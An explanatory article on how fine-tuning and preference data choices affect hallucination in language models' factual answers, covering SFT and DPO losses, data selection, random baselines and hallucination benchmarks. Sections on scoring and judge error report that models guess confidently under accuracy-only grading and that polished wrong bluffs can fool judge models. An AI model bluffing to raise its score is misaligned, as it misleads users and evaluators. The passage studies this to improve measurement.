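# How the choice of fine-tuning and preference data affects hallucination in language models' factual answers

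## How models are fine-tuned on facts, and where data selection enters

A large language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Models sometimes answer factual questions with false statements in the same assured tone as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (*pretraining*), then adapt the resulting base model to answer questions and follow instructions (*post-training*). The post-training examples change how often the finished model hallucinates, and researchers have proposed many rules for choosing them.

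Most of the evidence on those rules comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights). Results from these models may not carry over to the largest systems. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### What a pretrained model stores

During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to make the next token of real text more probable, and the weights come to store facts as a by-product. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), an example from *Physics of Language Models* (2024). That paper puts a model's capacity at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Li works with a range of 2 to 4 bits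 per parameter and illustrates how much capacity one fact takes. If an institution's founding year could be any of some 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits. A model that hasn't stored the year cannot infer it, because nothing else it has stored implies the answer.

How often a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound: after pretraining, a model should hallucinate on at least the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn, and to base models before any post-training.

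How the weights store a fact is less settled. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the common account, in which an early attention layer (attention moves information between tokens) gathers the tokens of a name into one internal representation. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act as a key-value store, with the name as key and information about the named entity as value. A late attention layer picks out the attribute that the text calls for, such as a birthplace rather than an employer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in a single-layer model, where the learned vector for the subject already contains its attributes, superimposed, and the feed-forward layer only selects among them. On either account, fine-tuning changes the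 same weights that store the facts.

Zucchet and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, such as being able to name France's capital however the question is worded, from memorisation, such as being able to reproduce one sentence about Paris. The usual test for knowledge is to ask the model questions.

### Closed-book question answering

The standard way to ask a model factual questions is *closed-book question answering*, a task named by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. The model receives only the question, with no documents, search results or other outside material, and has to write out the answer. Roberts and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand, whereas a system that may consult an encyclopedia is taking an open-book exam. They took their questions from existing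 collections with reference answers, including TriviaQA, a set from quiz-league websites, and Natural Questions, a set of web queries.

Evaluators can check the answers, count the false ones and report a hallucination rate. In the closed-book setting, the model answers without consulting documents, so a misleading document can't be the cause of an error. Roberts and colleagues observed that their model gave realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. It could instead have abstained, for example by answering "I don't know", and fine-tuning can shift a model towards either behaviour.

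### Supervised fine-tuning

Current post-training recipes typically draw on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (*WildTrace*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with them in that order. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates during training. SFT and DPO train the model on sets of examples, so the choice of examples affects them most directly.

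In SFT, developers train the model on questions paired with the answers it should give. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the technique to behaviour cloning, in which a machine imitates an expert's demonstrations and receives no reward signal. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

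where $x$ is the question, $y$ the target answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that answer under a model with weights $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2. The loss on this example is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.22.

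The formula does not account for whether the target answer is true, so training on "Sydney" would raise the probability of "Sydney" in the same way. It also does not distinguish a fact the model has partly learned from one it has never encountered. In both cases, the target starts out improbable and training makes it more likely. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that SFT reinforces good demonstrations but has no direct way to make a fluent wrong answer less likely.

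### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is one question with two answers, one labelled better (*chosen*) and the other worse (*rejected*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure, in which the model that comes out of SFT writes both answers and people state which they prefer. Many datasets instead use answers from other models, or have a second language model or a reward model (a network trained to score answers) do the judging.

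DPO rests on an assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Earlier methods first fitted a reward model to the labels. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that the best solution to this problem ties the reward to the model's own probabilities:

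$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the question alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same question. What remains is a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Let $\Delta_w$ be the log-ratio in that formula for the chosen answer, which is the amount by which its log-probability now exceeds its log-probability under the reference model. Let $\Delta_l$ be the same amount for the rejected answer. Averaged over all pairs in the dataset, the loss is

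$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

In a worked example using the capital question, "Canberra" is chosen, "Sydney" is rejected and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.60. At the start, the model in training (the *policy*) equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Training then raises the log-probability of "Canberra" by 2 and lowers that of "Sydney" by 3, so their probabilities become about 0.74 and 0.03. The log-ratios now differ by 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The table adds two variations.

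| Situation | Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy equals reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| "Canberra" up, "Sydney" down | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both down, "Sydney" by more | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Same model as in the second row, but with "Sydney" labelled as chosen | −3 | +2 | −5 | 0.974 |

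The third row has the same loss as the second, even though the correct answer has become *less* likely, at about 0.04. This is possible because DPO controls only the relative probability of the two answers. Nearly all the probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which might include "Melbourne". *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this shift of probability away from the chosen answer "likelihood displacement", and traces the harmful cases to pairs whose two answers are very similar.

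The fourth row differs from the second only in its label, yet the loss is twice as high, and the next training step would push the model towards "Sydney". Rafailov and colleagues find that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, gives more weight to a pair the more strongly the model's current ordering contradicts the label. The weight is 0.50 in the first row, 0.38 in the second and 0.62 in the fourth. Pairs that the model already orders as labelled, by a wide margin, contribute little, so developers have reason to be selective about which pairs they pay to label.

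### From a pool of data to a trained model

One can lay out the work of building such a dataset, for SFT or for DPO, in five steps.

1. **Gather a pool.** Developers collect many more questions than they will use. For preference data they also need candidate answers, and they decide here whether the model in training writes them (*on-policy* data) or other models do.
2. **Score it.** A formula assigns each question or pair a number. The number may reflect the length of the answer, whether the model already gets the question right, or how widely its sampled answers scatter, which entropy scores measure.
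3. **Select.** A rule turns scores into a decision, for instance by keeping the top thousand or everything above a threshold. To select at random, developers ignore the scores.
4. **Label.** Someone or something supplies the verdict. In SFT this is the target answer, and a decision to teach "I don't know" in place of a fact belongs here. In preference data it is the mark for chosen and rejected.
5. **Train.** Developers run SFT or DPO on the result, and settle matters such as $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data.

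Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the two components that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) identifies in every selection method. The utility function maps each data point to a number, and the selection mechanism uses that number to determine whether the point is included.

Selection comes before labelling when labels are expensive. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) draw a large batch of questions, have the current model write two answers to each, score the pairs, and send only the highest-ranking ones to a judge. They train the model on the judged pairs, then repeat the process with the improved model until the labelling budget runs out. In other work, the labels come first. Albalak and colleagues treat annotation as an optional stage before selection, and an SFT dataset normally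 already includes answers.

The order of labelling and selection matters for interpreting results, because a selection score computed after labelling can use the labels. For example, *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) proposes a score that divides the gap between two answers' rewards by a measure of how different the answers are. The sign of the same gap determines which answer is labelled as chosen. Pairs selected this way differ from randomly drawn pairs in how clear-cut their labels are, as well as in their questions and answers.

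Labelling varies just as much. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe how Olmo 3's developers labelled their pairs. For 125,000 pairs, they always marked the answer of a model with 32 billion parameters as chosen and that of a model with 0.6 billion as rejected, without a judge comparing the two. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from the output of 23 models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data is the Algorithm* that most leading developers do not disclose their pairs. In the open datasets they examined, the chosen answer was often not the better one.

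### Selection method and preference signal

The *selection method* is the rule that decides which questions or pairs from the pool go on to labelling and training. The *preference signal* is the information in the chosen and rejected labels. Suppose a pool contains "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of France?", and the model is asked each question ten times. It answers "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times to the first, and "Paris" every time to the second. A selection method that favours uncertain questions would pick only the Australian one. The information that "Canberra" is the better answer has to come from a judge's label, which may be wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues use this question to illustrate how annotators can prefer a confident, elaborate "Sydney" to a bare "Canberra". Their remedy is to swap the labels wherever the chosen answer is false and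 the rejected one is true, which changes the preference signal but not the selection of questions.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, formalise the distinction by writing a preference example as $(x, y_1, y_2, c)$, where $c$ records which answer won. They split its probability into three factors: how often the question $x$ comes up, how likely the model is to write the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and how likely a judge is to prefer one to the other. Selecting data before labelling changes which triples $(x, y_1, y_2)$ reach training, but not the judge's verdict on any given triple. Kim and colleagues add that collecting more data reduces uncertainty about the questions and answers but does not remove noise in the judgments.

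Studies of selection methods often report that hallucination fell after training on the selected data. A comparison with the untrained model cannot show whether the selection caused the fall, because randomly chosen data with the same kind of labels might have reduced hallucination as much. A *random baseline* tests this by repeating the training on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool and labelled by the same judge. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) calls random selection "a strong and essential baseline", and for Muldrew and colleagues it amounts to ordinary DPO. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison. For any given judge, they changed only the rule for picking pairs and held the question pool, the starting model, the generation of answers and the training budget fixed.

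With $H_0$ for the hallucination rate before training, $H_R$ for the rate after training on random data and $H_S$ for the rate after training on selected data, the reported fall splits into two parts:

$$H_0 - H_S = (H_0 - H_R) + (H_R - H_S)$$

Suppose the hallucination rate is 40% at baseline, 30% after fine-tuning on a random sample of the pool, and 29% after fine-tuning on selected data. A paper could truthfully report that its method cut hallucination by 11 percentage points, although the selection accounted for only one of them.

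The labels do not account for all of the first bracket, since any fine-tuning also changes the style and length of answers and how readily the model abstains. Isolating their effect requires keeping the same pairs and reversing or scrambling the labels. The second bracket can also hide an effect of the labels. Uncertain questions are more likely to produce a pair with one true and one false answer, where a model can learn a fact from the label, but they may also be the questions on which a judge makes the most mistakes.

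## How hallucination is measured on factual questions

The hallucination rates $H_0$, $H_R$ and $H_S$ in the formula above can be defined in several ways. Researchers divide the same count of wrong answers by different totals, and which of two models does better can depend on the total used.

### Grading short answers

For short answers, the simplest measure is *exact match*. A script converts the model's answer and the accepted reference answers to a standard form, typically by removing capitals, punctuation and articles. It then checks whether the answer is identical to any reference. With $\hat{y}_j$ for the converted answer to question $j$, $G_j$ for the set of accepted answers and $N$ for the number of questions,

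$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j \in G_j\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The script would reject "It's Canberra" if the only reference were "Canberra". Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, therefore add a second check. A small language model decides whether the answer follows logically from the reference, and they accept it if it does. This check may be too lenient with vague answers, since "a city in Australia" also follows from "Canberra". Many newer tests leave the grading to a large language model, which can also recognise an abstention.

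Suppose a grader finds $c$ right answers, $i$ wrong ones and $a$ abstentions, which add up to $N$. Accuracy is $c/N$, and there are three common ways to express the errors:

$$\text{overall error rate} = \frac{i}{N}, \qquad \text{attempted error rate} = \frac{i}{c+i}, \qquad \text{AA-Omniscience rate} = \frac{i}{i+a}$$

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. The attempted error rate is the share of the model's answers that are false. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and is the share of those that it answered falsely instead of abstaining. It is named after a benchmark that reports it as the "hallucination rate".

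The table applies these measures to three imaginary models, each with the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Abstained | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| Overall error rate | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Attempted error rate | 37.5% | 25% | 26.3% |
| AA-Omniscience rate | 60% | 27.3% | 83.3% |

Model C has a lower overall error rate than A (25% against 30%) and a lower attempted error rate (26.3% against 37.5%). But its AA-Omniscience rate is much higher (83.3% against 60%), because there were only 30 questions C didn't answer correctly, and it gave false answers to 25 of them. Someone who believes whatever the model answers is better off with C, while A is preferable for someone who wants a model to decline when it doesn't have the right answer.

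The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise when a model improves. If A learned the answers to the 20 questions it had abstained on, it would have 70 right answers, 30 wrong ones and no abstentions, and its rate would rise from 60% to 100%. Interpreting the rate therefore always requires knowing the accuracy too.

Model B shows the opposite danger, since it has the lowest error on all three measures but also the fewest right answers. It differs from model A only in that 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones became abstentions. The section on training models to say "I don't know" covers this trade-off. Studies of fine-tuning may also report forgetting, the share of facts that a model gets right before training but wrong afterwards.

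### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, built the benchmark behind the AA-Omniscience rate. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes ambiguous ones, and the developers try each question on leading models to keep the set difficult. The models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only when confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

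A grading model then sorts the answers into four classes, because some are accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With $p$ for the number of partially correct answers, the full definitions are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

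The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on every question scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch.

The launch results include a real case of the reversal in the table. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. But Haiku answered far fewer questions, and if we leave partially correct answers aside, about 58% of its answers were false, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

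In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of its benchmark, which drops questions that had become too easy. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it even though they haven't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

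Fable was the most accurate model on this test, but its accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12 in every 100 questions wrongly. It failed to get 21 in 100 right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 that it answered wrongly, is roughly 57%, give or take six points for rounding. The two Gemini models answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, since the questions they didn't get right are only part of the total.

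LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third for lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that small can store few of the specialist facts in this test, so it presumably ranks this high because it often abstains. Artificial Analysis also includes the hallucination rate in its general ranking of models, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model can therefore rise a little in that ranking by abstaining more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one of two reasons for that model's gains.

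Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be very different from those measured by others, so a percentage is of little use to readers who don't know its test and denominator. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the older questions, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post put the same model's rate at 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) found that the company changed this to 2% within hours.

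### SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single undisputed answer. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and many questions overlapped or came from a few topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. It removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and rewrote the grading model's instructions.

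The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline number is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}$$

Models A, B and C would score 55.6%, 56.3% and 71.8%. If a model's true overall error rate is 30%, its measured rate on a set of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point improvement from a method of choosing data could easily be luck.

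### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which scores a false answer the same as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why hallucination persists after post-training. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest mark should guess whenever they don't know the answer, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

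If a grader gives only 0 or 1, and abstentions always get 0, abstaining can never have a higher expected score than giving the answer the model considers most likely. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much while the tests that developers compete on still penalize abstaining.

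Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when $q > t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. With $t = 0$ the penalty disappears and the test is an ordinary exam again.

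The same calculation works for the other measures in this section. The table gives the confidence above which model A would, on average, improve its score by guessing on a question it had abstained on.

| Measure | Confidence at which guessing starts to pay for model A |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Above 0% |
| SimpleQA F-score | Above 27.8% (half the current F-score) |
| AA-Omniscience net score | Above 50% |
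| Attempted error rate | Above 62.5% (the current share of answers that are right) |
| Overall error rate | Never |
| AA-Omniscience rate | Never |

The F-score favours some guesses that are more likely wrong than right, and judging models by the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate alone favours a model that never answers. The benchmark's net score matches Kalai and colleagues' scheme with $t = 0.5$, except that its instructions tell the model to be confident without stating the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some unstated penalty.

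Their theorem concerns the best strategy under a given grader, but how strongly developers' pursuit of benchmark scores shapes a model's behaviour is an empirical question. Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the grader's verdict is the training signal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding correctness alone often makes models give more wrong answers in other subject areas. They had the model state its confidence in each answer and added a Brier score to the reward to penalise the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. Accuracy and the match between confidence and correctness both improved. SFT and DPO don't use a correctness reward, but developers create similar pressure when they keep whichever fine-tuned model has the highest accuracy.

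### Long answers and judges' scores

A biography may contain thirty claims, and a single verdict of right or wrong would discard most of what a grader could learn from it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore* for such answers. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information, and a checker compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, the answer's score is the share of them that the source supports:

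$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{k \in A_y}\mathbf{1}\left[k \text{ is supported}\right]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to, which excludes abstentions. The share of unsupported claims, $1 - f(y)$, can be higher than the hallucination rate because a claim can be true without appearing in the source.

Other studies ask a judge model to rate each answer, for example from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and count every answer below a cut-off as a hallucination. With $s_j$ for the rating of answer $j$ and $\tau$ for the cut-off,

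$$H_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[s_j < \tau\right]$$

If five answers are rated 3, 4, 6, 6 and 9, and those rated below a cut-off count as hallucinations, the hallucination rate is 40% with a cut-off of 5 and 80% with a cut-off of 7. If fine-tuning raises the two sixes to sevens, the rate halves at the higher cut-off and stays the same at the lower one. Because the cut-off can change the result in this way, it helps to know whether researchers chose it before looking at the results.

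### Detector scores

Some studies measure how well a *detector* picks out a model's wrong answers. The detector gives each answer a score for how suspect it is, and researchers usually summarise its performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn right answer, with ties counting half:

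$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The formula always compares one wrong answer with one right answer, so the Score doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. A model that is wrong on 5% of questions and one that is wrong on 95% could both have an AUROC of 0.8.

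Li and colleagues provide an example in which hallucination detection improved while the model's accuracy got worse. Their detector uses semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, so they fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to vary their answers more. For Qwen2.5-7B on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, SFT followed by DPO on varied answers raised the detector's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.8%.

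Ordinary SFT, without the varied answers, raised AUROC to 0.803 in the same test and cut accuracy to 48.0%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore didn't depend on the special data. DPO on varied answers alone reached an AUROC of 0.807 with no loss of accuracy. A developer can lower hallucination by using a detector to withhold suspect answers, but must count the wrong answers that remain and the right answers withheld to show that this works.

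### Confident errors and expressed uncertainty

The definitions so far treat all wrong answers alike. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that researchers have been using one name for different kinds of failure. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, all from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

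They propose to sort the questions that a model gets wrong by asking each one again in other ways. The variations include up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words, none of which gives a hint. Each question then gets one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one variation produces the right answer, so the model seems to have stored the fact but failed to produce it the first time.
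- *Expressed uncertainty*: no variation produces the right answer, and in at least one the model abstains or says that it is unsure.
- *Confabulation*: the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt.

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. They would count a hedged wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney", as uncertainty. AA-Omniscience would count it as incorrect, because its grader uses "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer.

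They applied the scheme to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. At first, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

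Part of that fall comes from how questions are labelled. A question no longer counts as confabulation if the model expresses doubt under any variation, and the new instruction adds a variation designed to elicit doubt. The model may still answer the original question with a confident falsehood. The split between semantic illusion and confabulation also depends on how many variations are tried. Adding more can only move questions from confabulation to semantic illusion, and some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues found that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases.

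The categories predict which errors are easier to fix. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. They also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which this definition doesn't count as hallucination. When the model could say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations.

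The scheme separates improvements from fine-tuning that a single error rate would combine. A fine-tuned model might produce facts it had already stored but previously failed to state, abstain where it used to confabulate, or state facts it learned from the training examples.

### Gains that don't reflect better answers

**Answer length.** Suppose a model writes biographies with ten claims, seven of them supported, and after fine-tuning writes only the four claims it is most confident in, all supported. Its FActScore rises from 70% to 100%, although it has learned no new facts and its biographies contain three fewer true claims. Under exact match, a model can likewise gain accuracy without learning new facts by answering "Canberra" instead of writing a full sentence. With a judge model, long answers can score higher because, as Kalai and colleagues note, language models used as graders occasionally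 mark a wrong bluff as correct.

**Judge error.** If a judge passes a fraction $m$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $n$ of right ones, a true error rate $w$ appears as

$$w_{\text{measured}} = w(1-m) + (1-w)\,n$$

If 40% of answers are wrong, and the judge passes 10% of the wrong answers ($m = 0.10$) and rejects 5% of the correct ones ($n = 0.05$), the measured rate is 39%. If fine-tuning then makes the wrong answers more polished, so that the judge passes 25% of them, the measured rate falls to 33% even though just as many answers are wrong. This risk is greatest when the same judge labelled the preference pairs, because training may then have taught the model the kinds of error that this judge overlooks. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human grading helps. Jackson and colleagues tried several grading models and chose the one that agreed best with people.

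Model B has half the overall error rate of model A but gives no more right answers, because it abstains more often. If a study reports only wrong answers, readers can't tell whether a model has learned more facts or just abstains more, so the study should also report the number of right answers and abstentions.

**Overlap with the test set.** Fine-tuning questions often come from the same public collections as the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test questions also occur, reworded, in the training data, and the model answered 20 of those 50 correctly before fine-tuning. If it learns all 50, accuracy rises by three percentage points even if it improves on nothing else. A data selection method could then appear better than random sampling only because it picked more of these questions. Keeping test questions private guards against this. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and withholds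 others. When it compared 86 models on the two sets, the average net scores were within 0.2 points of each other, with no sign that publication had inflated the results.

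## What unfamiliar facts do during supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is computed the same way for stored and unfamiliar facts. Some researchers therefore suspected that a model trained to answer questions it has no stored answer to may learn to hallucinate, making up answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a controlled experiment whose design several later studies reuse.

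### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To find out which facts a model already knew, Gekhman and colleagues tested the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a set of questions such as "Where was [name] born?" built from triples in the Wikidata database. For each question they wrote 10 prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen questions of the same kind and their answers. The model answered every prompt once *greedily*, always taking the most probable next token, and 16 times with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. A script checked whether each answer exactly matched the reference.

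| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one random one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
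| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Querying the model repeatedly matters because its answer can change with the wording of the prompt. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model answered "Belmopan" to some prompts and "Punta Gorda" to others, so with a single query, the question's category would have depended on which prompt was used. The Unknown label was largely accurate, since after fine-tuning on other facts, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Exact match rejects some good answers. When the researchers checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 10 were paraphrases of the reference answer or were broader or narrower than it.

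### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the share of Unknown questions ranging from 0 to 100%. They trained a model on each set for 50 epochs (passes over the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and they also recorded the model's state at that point. Keeping that version is called *early stopping*.

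The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had stored in pretraining. A version that scores lower therefore gives false answers to more questions that the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations, whether the model has lost the fact or fails to produce it. A third of the test questions were Unknown, which is why even the best accuracies below are under 45%.

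Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, regardless of how long the model was trained. But because the sets had a fixed size, more Unknown questions also meant fewer known ones, which might have caused the drop. To test this, the researchers removed the Unknown questions from each set and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the Unknown questions themselves had little effect. After 50 epochs, models trained on the unfiltered sets were much less accurate than those trained on the filtered ones.

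The timing explains this. The model learned Unknown answers far more slowly than known ones, and at the early-stopping point it reproduced most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The damage came later, as it learned the rest. A linear regression over all training sets and epochs summarises the pattern:

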